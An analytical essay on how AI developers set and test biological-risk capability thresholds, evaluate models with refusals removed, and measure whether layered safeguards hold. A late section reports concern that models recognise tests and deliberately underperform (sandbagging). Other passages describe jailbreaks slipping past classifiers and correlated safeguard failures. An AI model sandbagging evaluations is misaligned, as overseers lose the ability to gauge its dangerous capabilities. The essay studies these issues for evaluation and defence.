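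A company that adds safeguards when it cannot rule out a dangerous ability needs a lower test cutoff than one that waits for proof. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models with the ability nearly always score above 50% on some test and models without it nearly always score below 70%. The company that waits for proof would act at 70%, and the more cautious one would act at 50%. If a model scored 60%, only the cautious company would add safeguards, even though both policies set the same capability threshold.

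### The kinds of test cutoff

The simplest cutoff is a fixed score, such as OpenAI's indicative 80% on its test of biological risk knowledge. Anyone can see whether a model has passed it, but it is harder to say what passing means. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a model that knows 73% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 80%. The company also needs other evidence to show that 80% is the point at which a novice becomes dangerous, such as how people with known laboratory experience do on the same questions.

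A threshold set at parity with experts compares the model with people whose abilities we roughly understand, but the result depends heavily on which people. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the variants of OpenAI's flagship scored far above the human experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey used a harder standard, matching a top team of virologists. Once every new model beats the experts, the cutoff no longer separates a model that is slightly better than they are from one that is far better. And an expert who answers a written question correctly can usually do the work too, but a novice reading the model's answer may not be able to.

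Testers can also count critical errors, meaning mistakes serious enough to make a plan fail. This suits laboratory work better than an average score, because a procedure with 19 correct steps and one fatal mistake fails completely. A model that gets each step of a 20-step procedure right 90% of the time gets the whole procedure right only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is 82%. An improvement that looks minor on a question-by-question score can therefore turn a plan that usually fails into one that usually works. BioLP-bench, one of the tests that xAI (2025) listed, checks a related skill. Testers insert one critical error into a laboratory protocol, and the model has to find it.

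Averages can mislead here as well. Suppose a company considers a model safe if its plans average at least four critical errors. If nine plans have five errors each and the tenth has none, the average is 4.5 and the model passes, although one plan in ten works. A better cutoff would limit the share of plans with no critical errors. With either cutoff, an expert who overlooks an error will make the model seem more dangerous than it is.

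A maximum answer rate instead measures how well safeguards hold in a model presumed to have the dangerous ability. xAI's was the clearest numerical criterion in any of the five companies' frameworks. Its *Risk Management Framework Draft* (February 2025) had left such thresholds to a future version. By December, xAI's policy was to deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry from an internal benchmark that xAI had built with SecureBio.

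xAI's criterion was easy to understand, but it counted every question equally. xAI restricted several kinds of help, including planning an attack, evading supply controls and carrying out certain laboratory methods. If the benchmark had 200 restricted questions, a model could answer nine of them (4.5%) and still pass. Those nine might be spread across all the topics, or they might all concern the step that attackers find hardest. A separate limit for each step would have caught the second case.

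The choice of questions also affects whether a model meets a threshold. On a broader set of requests that broke xAI's safety policy, the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports answer rates of 7% for the version with extended reasoning and 5% for the version without it, neither of which is below 1 in 20. The biology criterion didn't apply to that set, so xAI broke no promise, but a slightly different choice of questions could evidently have changed the result. Meta also tracks how often attempts to break its safeguards succeed. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the aim as driving that number "as low as possible", which doesn't set a threshold.

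### Deriving an uplift cutoff

The remaining kind of cutoff is an uplift ratio, which is the success of people who use the model divided by the success of people who don't. It is the cutoff most closely tied to a risk threshold, because a company can derive it from how much harm it considers tolerable. The numbers in the following derivation are invented.

Start with the world without the model. Suppose that there is one attempted attack every ten years, that 1% of attempts succeed, and that a success kills 100,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 × 0.01 × 100,000, or 100 a year. If the model multiplies the chance of success by R and changes nothing else, expected deaths become 100 × R, so the model adds:

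**added deaths a year = 100 × (R − 1)**

The company decides that it could accept up to 150 added deaths a year and that 400 or more would be clearly too many. Solving for R at each limit shows that an uplift of at most 2.5 times is acceptable and one of 5 times or more is a significant added risk. Between those values, the company will have to use its judgement.

It then runs a trial in which two groups of novices write plans for the same task and experts mark the plans out of 100. The group with only the internet averages 25%, and the group with the model averages 60%. The ratio is 60 / 25 = 2.4, just under the acceptable limit.

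But no model could have reached the upper limit of 5 times in this trial. Nobody can score more than 100%, so the highest possible ratio was 100 / 25 = 4. Even a model that led every novice to a perfect plan would have fallen into the zone where the company uses its judgement.

The ceiling is always 1 divided by the score of the group without the model:

| Score without the model | Highest possible ratio | Score with the model that gives 5 times |
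|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 25% |
| 10% | 10 | 50% |
| 20% | 5 | 100% |
| 25% | 4 | Impossible |
| 40% | 2.5 | Impossible |

Before the trial, a small pilot with a few unaided novices would show a company roughly where the ratio's ceiling is. A harder task would raise the ceiling, but if the task is too hard, almost nobody succeeds without the model and the ratio becomes erratic. If one unaided novice in 50 succeeds, for example, a second success by luck would cut the ratio in half.

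Another fix is to compare odds, which have no maximum. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 60% chance is odds of 1.5 and a 25% chance is odds of one third. If we treat the two scores as chances of success, the odds ratio is 4.5. The company can't compare 4.5 with its limits of 2.5 and 5, because it derived those for a ratio of chances. It would have to derive new limits for the odds ratio.

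I have also assumed something that's much less secure than the arithmetic.

The derivation uses the ratio from the trial as the ratio for real attacks. A plan that earns 60% of the marks does not have a 60% chance of working, and it may have no chance if it lost marks on an essential step. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed also did not think a laboratory result carried over in full, since their estimate of the risk only about doubled when five times as many novices succeeded. A company that adopted their view would set a much looser cutoff than 5 times for the same amount of tolerable harm.

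The ratio also depends on what the comparison group may use. Google measures added harm against a world without generative AI, and Anthropic suggests measuring CB-2 against a world with only the best models of 2023. These fixed baselines are hard to apply because anyone who searches the internet today will come across AI-written answers. But a baseline that moves with the technology is worse. Suppose each new model gives 1.5 times the uplift of the one before it. Every release would stay under a limit of 2.5 if the company compared it only with its predecessor, but after three releases uplift would be about 3.4 times the starting level.

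### Timing and safety margins

A company that sets its cutoff after seeing the score can put it slightly above the score. Setting the cutoff first prevents this, but companies disagree about how far ahead to set it. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, relied on evaluations specified in advance. Anthropic dropped this approach in October 2024, arguing that predefined tests may miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

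That objection is fair against writing test scores into a policy meant to last for years, but much weaker against writing them down a week before the test. A company could choose the best test available, record the cutoff and its reasons, give a copy to an outside evaluator, and only then run the model. It could still improve its tests later, and would give up only the ability to reinterpret a result it didn't like.

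The cutoff also has to concern something an attacker needs and doesn't already have. A 95% score on questions that any novice can answer with a search engine would be a poor measure of risk. For its December framework, xAI sensibly worked with outside specialists to find the steps where attackers get stuck, and restricted help with those.

A threshold also needs a margin for capabilities that testers failed to draw out of the model. In its review of its first year, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as generating several answers and keeping the best one. If a model solves a task on 30% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, at least one of five will succeed 83% of the time. The single-attempt success rate therefore greatly understates what a patient user who can recognise the right answer could get from the model.

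Models also improve after testing, as developers train them further and users connect them to better tools. Anthropic's original policy allowed for this with a sixfold buffer, meant to keep the tested model well short of the dangerous level as the company scaled up. The company later found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence, so it had been relying on rough estimates. The 2024 policy replaced the sixfold figure with informal forecasts of how further training would affect the results.

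Google uses an alert threshold, which a model should reach before it reaches the critical level. As an invented example, suppose a score of 80% would indicate the dangerous ability, scores rise by up to 10 points between full assessments, and better elicitation might add another 5. The alert threshold should then be 65% or lower. A model that scored 68% would get a closer look while there was still time to prepare safeguards.

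Google may, however, adjust the alert if progress is so fast that the buffer is no longer adequate. It may also update the alert after a model has reached it, if the company judges that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This can be reasonable, since an alert that harmless models trigger isn't useful. But Google could also start changing the alert whenever a model reaches it, and an outsider would have trouble telling the difference. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the latest version an improvement overall, but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Publishing a reason for each change to an alert would help outsiders assess whether the change was justified.

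### Thresholds that companies changed or dropped

The record is mixed on whether companies loosen their thresholds when a model gets close to them, as critics often suspect. The most common change has been to replace a number or a firm rule with a judgement.

xAI's 1-in-20 criterion is the plainest example. In December 2025 the company said that it planned to add further thresholds tied to other benchmarks. Six months later the new framework had none, and the existing one was gone. xAI now reviews "risk tiers" with "appropriate safety margins" and makes a final decision that reflects an overall judgement of the evidence. It gave no reason for the change. A single answer rate was a crude basis for a decision, so a broader review could be an improvement. But outsiders could have compared xAI's results with the old criterion, and they have no way to tell whether a given result falls within an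 "appropriate" margin. Since California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, the company also has one fewer specific commitment that it could be caught breaking.

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped distinguishing between "low" and "medium" risk and concentrated on whether a model reached High or Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The lower grades had little effect on release decisions, but they let readers see a model getting closer to the level that determined them.

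Anthropic has rewritten its upper biological threshold more than once. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. By early 2026 the threshold referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and in May 2026 Anthropic replaced that wording with the current test of whether a model can substitute for a world-leading specialist. The company called the May revision a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

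The new wording is more specific and more useful to a tester. It also seems to require a more capable model before the threshold applies. A model could save an expert team months of work, for example, without replacing a specialist whom the team could not otherwise recruit. Whether the change loosens the threshold depends on which kind of help would actually lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic said it made the change to track that threat more closely.

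Anthropic's larger change was to what happens when a model crosses a capability threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the original principle as "if-then": if a model exceeded a certain capability level, the company should introduce stricter safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite kept capability thresholds but turned the most demanding responses to them into recommendations for the whole industry.

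Meta changed its wording in the other direction, from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario to whether it would "substantially contribute" to one. A model can contribute substantially to an attack that was possible without it, so more models should cross the new threshold. Meta also promised in its earlier framework to "stop development" of a model that reached its critical level and could not be made safe. The corresponding sentence in the new version refers only to a table of measures.

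None of these is a clear case of a company raising the score limit on a biological test because a model had just exceeded it. That is only partly reassuring, because a company whose threshold has no number can release a model without raising one.

### When a rival has already released a similar model

Some frameworks let a company take its competitors' models into account. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival laboratory released a high-risk model (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*). Google may look more favourably on releasing a model if another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, because releasing Google's model would then probably add little risk. It may also accept weaker protection of a model's weights for a similar reason.

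Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic's earlier policy promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The company no longer makes that promise, although it says the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

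The argument is correct for a single decision, since withholding one more model does little good if an attacker can already get the same help elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, their models can together exceed a risk limit that each company claims to meet. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that either of two poorly protected models alone would add 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, and that both together would add 0.55, because most attackers need only one. Withdrawing either model would then reduce the risk by only 0.05 points. Each company could truthfully say that it was well under a limit of 0.1 points, even though the two models together added more than five times that amount.

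Such a clause is also hard to apply, because a company has to know how capable its rival's model is and how well the safeguards work. It can send questions to the public version but usually can't switch the safeguards off, so it will know much less about the rival's model than about its own. A company that wants to launch has a reason to resolve that uncertainty in its own favour.

Anthropic requires its regular risk reports to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company thinks its own contribution is small. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both explicitly approve the report. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it on their own.

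Anthropic also promises to delay in some circumstances, for instance when it has a significant lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But this promise applies only to models the policy calls "highly capable", meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. A model that crossed CB-2 but not the research threshold would not trigger it. The company says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but it will not necessarily hold back a release in the meantime.

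## Testing what the model can do without safeguards

A developer with a capability threshold has to find out whether its model has the ability in question, but the version that customers will use may refuse the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives an example. SecureBio tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could get a genetic design past the checks on DNA orders. The launch version refused outright, so testing it alone would have shown no ability. A variant of the same model without refusals got the highest score that SecureBio had ever recorded on the task.

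A model's ability to help with biological misuse matters even if it normally refuses, because refusals sometimes fail. An attacker might trick the model into answering, steal its weights or talk their way into a trusted access programme. By testing the model without safeguards, the developer can see how much depends on them.

### Removing the refusals

A developer can switch off the system-level classifiers, but trained refusals are in the model's weights, so removing them takes a different version of the model, which evaluators call "railfree" or "helpful-only". This version may not match the finished product. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but fewer restrictions, the company ran much of its biological testing on an earlier helpful-only snapshot. That snapshot occasionally refused or did poorly on a small fraction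 of the harmful biology tasks, though Anthropic thought this made no significant difference to its conclusions. Still, an unfinished model and leftover refusals would both tend to lower the score, and underestimating a model's capabilities is more dangerous than overestimating them.

Testers also have to decide how to score the refusals that remain. Suppose testers ask a model 100 questions, and it refuses 30 and answers 49 of the other 70 correctly.

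| How the tester treats a refusal | Score |
|---|---|
| As a wrong answer | 49% |
| Leaves it out | 70% |
| As a right answer | 79% |

The true score lies between 49%, if the model knew none of the answers it withheld, and 79%, if it knew all of them. SecureBio leaves refusals out and calls the result "refusal-corrected". This assumes that the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered.

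Correcting a score by leaving out refused questions is harmless when a model refuses two questions in 100, but the result can be badly wrong when it refuses most of them. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a set of questions about especially worrying pathogens, the model refused almost none of them and scored 64.7%. Anthropic's much older Claude Opus 4 had a higher corrected score, but it had refused more than 90% of the questions, and those it answered were probably the most innocuous.

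OpenAI counts every refusal as correct, which gives the highest score the model could have earned given the questions it did answer. Scored this way, GPT-Rosalind-6 exceeds the company's cutoffs for High capability on three of four biological evaluations, according to Infobae. The method suits a company mainly worried about missing a dangerous ability, but it is useless for ranking models, because a model that refused every question would score 100%.

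Some refusals are also partial. On one task in a protein design benchmark, every GPT-5.5 run included a refusal statement, but in many runs the model then researched a "safer" alternative that met many of the original task's criteria. SecureBio's corrected score excludes any run with a refusal statement, so it left out all the evidence that the model could do part of this task.

### Five kinds of test

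Some tests resemble the act that worries the developer much more closely than others do. The table starts with the least realistic.

| Test | What testers measure | Comparison group | Effort | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | The model's answers to hard written questions | Experts who answer the same questions | Automated, with ten or more runs per model | Whether anyone could act on the answers |
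| Agentic tasks | Finished computer work, such as a design or a program | Experts, or existing software | Automated, with longer runs and more tools | Whether the product would work outside the computer |
| Expert probing | Specialists' opinions of the model's help | Usually none, only the specialist's own standards | Three specialists for about 22 hours in one case | Whether a novice would get the same help |
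| Novices at a computer | People's answers or written plans | Similar people with only the internet | 57 people for up to 13 hours per task in one study | Practical skill |
| Novices in a laboratory | People's finished laboratory work | Similar people with only the internet | 153 people for eight weeks in one trial | Getting materials and setting up a laboratory |

Developers can repeat only the quick tests for every model. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, sent its first findings four days later and finished its report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. An eight-week laboratory trial would not have fitted into the three weeks between delivery and release, even with participants ready to start, so evidence from laboratories will nearly always concern older models.

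### Knowledge questions

The best-known knowledge test in this field is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions, some with images, cover practical work in virology laboratories, including working out why an experiment failed. SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%.

The scoring makes this gap look larger than it is. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave models and experts questions that each listed four to ten statements, and the task was to identify all the correct ones. If a question has five statements and someone has the same chance of judging each one correctly, a score of 21.6% means getting about 74% of the statements right, and a score of 61% means getting about 91% right. Random guessing would score about 3%.

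The experts also worked under artificial conditions. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues, whereas a virologist with a failed experiment would probably ask a colleague first.

| Who took the test | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with only the internet | 5.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Human experts | 21.6% | SecureBio |
| Novices with mid-2025 models | 27.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
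| GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 54% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 58% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About 61% | SecureBio |

Claude Opus 5.5 appears next to GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of SecureBio's chart of results.

Differences of a few points between models mean little, especially when different organisations ran the tests. When Anthropic recently updated its own setup for this test, Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order although neither model had changed. SecureBio tries to avoid this problem by running all models through one standard procedure, and it publishes the results on a dashboard that covers nine companies.

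A model can also improve in one part of biology and get worse in another. GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by about three points on the virology test and did slightly better on the questions about worrying pathogens. But it scored lower on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers everyday laboratory methods, and on World Class Bio, 96 open questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. A developer that relied on either of those tests alone would have concluded the new model was less capable than the old one.

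### Agentic tasks

In an agentic test, the model gets tools such as a programming environment and has to produce finished work. SecureBio's ReproBAIT test, for example, requires it to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the papers that describe it. The railfree variant of GPT-6.2 Astra achieved between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published performance, so its copy outperformed the original on at least one task. This is a demanding test of computational biology, but legitimate research groups would also want a model to do this work.

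On tasks closer to misuse, it is hard to know whether what the model produces would work. Railfree GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% on SecureBio's task about the checks on DNA orders, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. Neither score measures a criminal's chance of success. GPT-5.6 Sol's record on this kind of task relied on an already known method, which SecureBio thought a malicious actor would find inconvenient in practice.

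Anthropic has become sceptical of its own version of the test and plans to retire it. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for only one of ten targets, but the company isn't confident that such results are much of a guide to success in the real world. The automatic grader can reject an approach that might work and pass a design with no biological function.

It reports clearer results on two long virology tasks, in which the model must design a complex process from beginning to end. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. The company took this to support its view that the model may have crossed CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons.

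For CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, the model must be compared with very good specialists. Anthropic uses an RNA sequence design task that 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning and biology have attempted since 2018. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, that model's average performance was better than three-quarters of these people but did not consistently match the top tenth. This comparison is more informative than a finding that a model beat the average expert.

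### Expert probing

Open-ended conversation lets experts follow up an interesting answer, unlike a fixed set of questions. Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours talking with GPT-5.5. One of them gave it a set of samples and a research aim, and the model proposed experiments that largely matched a real study that was not yet published. It also misread a paper and kept defending its mistake until the expert pointed it out. OpenAI had switched off only the external filters for this test, and in two experts' specialities the model still refused so often that they could not assess its knowledge.

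Anthropic quantifies such impressions by having its experts rate the model's help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a 3 means it is as useful as a knowledgeable specialist. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. Two of the three chemists judged it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

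One expert's opinion matters a lot in a group this small. If the three chemists' scores were 3, 3 and 0, the median would be 3 and the average 2. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but objects that the conclusion may rest on fewer than ten experts. It also criticises Anthropic for not having outsiders check the result, though the company did so for some other risks.

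In a more structured exercise, Anthropic gave five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. No team worked without it, so the exercise could not test that opinion or show how much of the generalists' success was due to the model rather than their own training.

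These results are weak evidence about novices. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found that it presented guesses as exact figures and made errors of a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its mistakes, while others built on them. An expert may therefore get far more out of a model than a novice would, despite needing it less.

### Novices at a computer

Trials with novices measure uplift directly. In the usual version, participants write plans and experts mark them. In Anthropic's virology trial of Mythos Preview (*Section 2*), the group without AI averaged 0.27 and the best group with the model averaged 0.68, about 2.5 times as much. The group with Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with the older Opus 4.6. Most such trials have been small. Zhang and colleagues mention groups of eight to ten people in earlier work, including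 the company trials that contributed to stricter protections for Claude Opus 4.

Their own study had 57 participants, all with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy and alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most did a single long task, either with or without models. The study covered eight sets of tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

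In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models were about 3.4 times as accurate, rising from about 5% to a little over 17%. The study reports them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On the questions about worrying pathogens, their accuracy rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, while experts scored 31.0%. The novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline.

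The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with access to models scored 25.3%. Many participants checked what the models told them, but a novice who overrules a correct answer does worse than one who copies it. An attacker could copy the answer, so in this case testing the model alone may better indicate what an attacker could obtain.

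Participants with models did no better on one set of tasks, which involved designing a complex virology procedure. They scored 53.4%, compared with 58.2% for those without models, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this made the tasks a test of reading rather than of finding information. If they are right, much of the benefit on other tasks may have come from finding the right source quickly. This result is less reliable than the rest because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

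Participants also unavoidably knew which group they were in, and people who expect AI to help may try harder when they have it. That could explain a small gain but is unlikely to explain a tripling.

### Novices in a laboratory

Laboratory trials use harmless substitutes for the dangerous work. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was investing in such studies. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public one. The forecasters in the survey by Parry and colleagues badly overestimated that trial's result.

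The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models had no safety classifiers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks covered basic skills and the main steps of building a harmless virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

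The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The two groups did not differ significantly on this measure or on any single task.

This is weaker evidence of no effect than it sounds. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real difference. They calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

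Other results favour the models. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the group without AI, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without. After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. At the low end of that range, AI would make success less likely. The high end is more useful because it implies that a fivefold effect on a typical task is very unlikely for these people and these models.

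The trial left out some of an attacker's hardest problems, such as getting materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one process. On the other hand, participants had only four hours of training in using AI and could not study outside the sessions. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

According to Cai in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, SecureBio has also had AI-written protocols checked in a real laboratory. If skilled people carry out such a protocol and it fails, the cause is more likely to be an error in the protocol than a mistake in carrying it out. The result would help explain a trial like Hong's, whose outcome doesn't show whether a failure came from bad instructions or poor laboratory technique.

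### How both novice studies can be right

The study by Zhang and colleagues suggests that AI more than triples a novice's success, while the laboratory study suggests that it makes little difference. Both teams used models from the same period, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so newer models cannot explain the gap. Chance might explain part of it, because the two studies' ranges just overlap. Zhang and colleagues' range starts at about 2.4 when converted into a ratio of success rates with and without AI, and the laboratory study's range ends at 2.62.

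The difference in tasks probably explains more. Zhang's participants could paste into a model questions that experts had already written with the right technical terms. In the laboratory, novices had to notice that something was wrong, work out what to ask and recognise a bad answer. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to show than to describe.

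Mistakes also matter more in a laboratory, where a procedure needs many correct decisions in a row. Even with AI, Zhang's novices got more than four-fifths of the work wrong. Hong and colleagues found that the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. The AI group ordered its first materials sooner than the internet group but was about as likely to order the right ones.

The control groups also differed. Zhang's had hours to find an answer, while Hong's had eight weeks and unlimited attempts. Given enough time, people with only the internet can learn much of what a model would have told them. More than half of Hong's control group grew cells successfully, so the ratio for that task could not have exceeded 1.8 even if everyone with AI had succeeded. On the harder tasks, practical difficulties stopped nearly everyone in both groups.

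The two results are therefore consistent. Models from mid-2025 greatly improved novices' answers to well-defined questions but helped them less with practical work. Neither study rules out a larger effect from later models. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which the best model beat 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and a year later GPT-5.5 beat all of them. If later models also make fewer errors with DNA sequences, they may have removed one of the obstacles that stopped Hong's participants, though users would still have to learn from text what a video shows easily.

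### Scores that come out too low

A low score may only mean that the testers gave the model too little time, computing power or help. The outside review of Mythos 5.1 raises this concern about the RNA design task. Human participants could spend up to two or three hours on it. The model had one million tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure text) and two hours for running its tools. A million tokens cost $50, while the reviewers estimate that a suitable scientist earns $150 to $250 an hour. They conclude that the humans had roughly 2 to 10 times the resources. They sensibly suggest that Anthropic publish how the score changes as the budget grows. Once the score stops rising, the testers have probably found the model's limit.

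Trivial errors can also make a model look less capable than it is. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology but lost marks for mistakes such as wrongly indented code, which an attacker who could program would fix in seconds.

A harder problem is that models increasingly recognise tests and might deliberately do badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging. The blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic conceding that Opus 4.6 can often tell a test from real use without saying so. Searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested will therefore miss some cases. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes that the new model's scores also fell slightly on OpenAI's tests for the High biological threshold, and worries about sandbagging.

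SecureBio's results give a little reason to doubt that explanation. A model hiding dangerous knowledge would presumably do worse on the most dangerous subjects. But GPT-6.2 Astra improved on virology and worrying pathogens, while its scores fell on everyday laboratory methods and highly specialised biology. That pattern looks more like an ordinary side effect of training. It is weak evidence, though, because a model might hold back on everything, or by the same amount in every version.

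A model whose refusals have been removed can still recognise a test and score below its real ability. To check for this, testers could compare its scores on hazardous questions with its scores on harmless questions that human experts find equally hard. If the model did much worse on the hazardous questions, the developer could not treat the low score as evidence that the model lacks dangerous capabilities until it had found the reason for the gap.

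### Scores that come out too high

A model or a participant may have already seen the answers to a test. Some of Zhang's participants found questions from two public tests online, and the researchers stopped collecting data early for one of those tests. A model could have read a public test during training. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists World Class Bio and its tests on molecular biology and human pathogens as non-public. Keeping tests private makes prior exposure less likely but prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes.

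Web search can have a similar effect. OpenAI originally reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 61.6% on World Class Bio. SecureBio had run that test with web search on, but the models used for comparison did not have it, and OpenAI later corrected the figure to 59.2%. The higher score was wrong for comparing models, though it may still have been a valid measure of danger, since a real user would have web search.

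Models can also use clues in a test's wording to find the answer. If the correct statements tend to be longer than the false ones, for example, a model can score well without knowing any virology. SecureBio has written a version of the Virology Capabilities Test that is more resistant to such shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, which suggests that the shortcuts SecureBio removed contributed little to its score.

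## Testing whether the safeguards hold

Once testers know what a model can do without safeguards, they turn the safeguards back on and test how much of that ability a malicious user could still use. Developers use several kinds of safeguards that can fail separately, so testing only the finished product can miss a serious fault.

### The layers

Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, so any copy of the weights includes them. xAI trains its model Grok to judge a user's intent as well as the wording of the request. The company reports that Grok often refuses after detecting that a task's stated purpose doesn't match the files it is working with.

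Classifiers can screen the user's request, the model's answer or both, either live or afterwards. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks that the live ones may have missed.

Account monitoring follows a user over time, which helps when no single message is strong evidence of misuse. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which Anthropic's classifiers flagged a request to draft a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The user was affiliated with a military research institute and tried to reach less restricted models after Claude refused. In response to cases like this, Anthropic banned some accounts and confined other suspicious ones to older, less capable models.

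Vetted access works as a safeguard because removing other safeguards for selected people lets the company keep its filters strict for everyone else. Anthropic checks by hand whether an applicant's organisation is legitimate, follows Anthropic's policies and keeps its information secure. OpenAI also sets conditions on use after approval. According to Infobae, organisations that use GPT-Rosalind-6 must have a qualified person review its output before it informs an experiment or a publication. The model still refuses requests to make biological weapons.

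The layers also affect one another. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the model was trained to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk. A tester with a new account could therefore get a different answer to the same question than a tester with a suspicious history. An attacker would presumably prefer the new account, so that is the one to test.

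### Why each layer needs its own test

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model fails to refuse 10% of harmful requests and a classifier misses 1%. If the two fail independently, 0.1% of harmful requests get past both. But if every request the classifier misses also gets past the model, 1% get through. The second case is plausible because a request that hides its purpose well enough to get past the classifier may get past the model for the same reason. A developer that measures each layer separately and multiplies the results could therefore underestimate the combined failure rate by a factor of ten, and only a test with both layers on would reveal the error.

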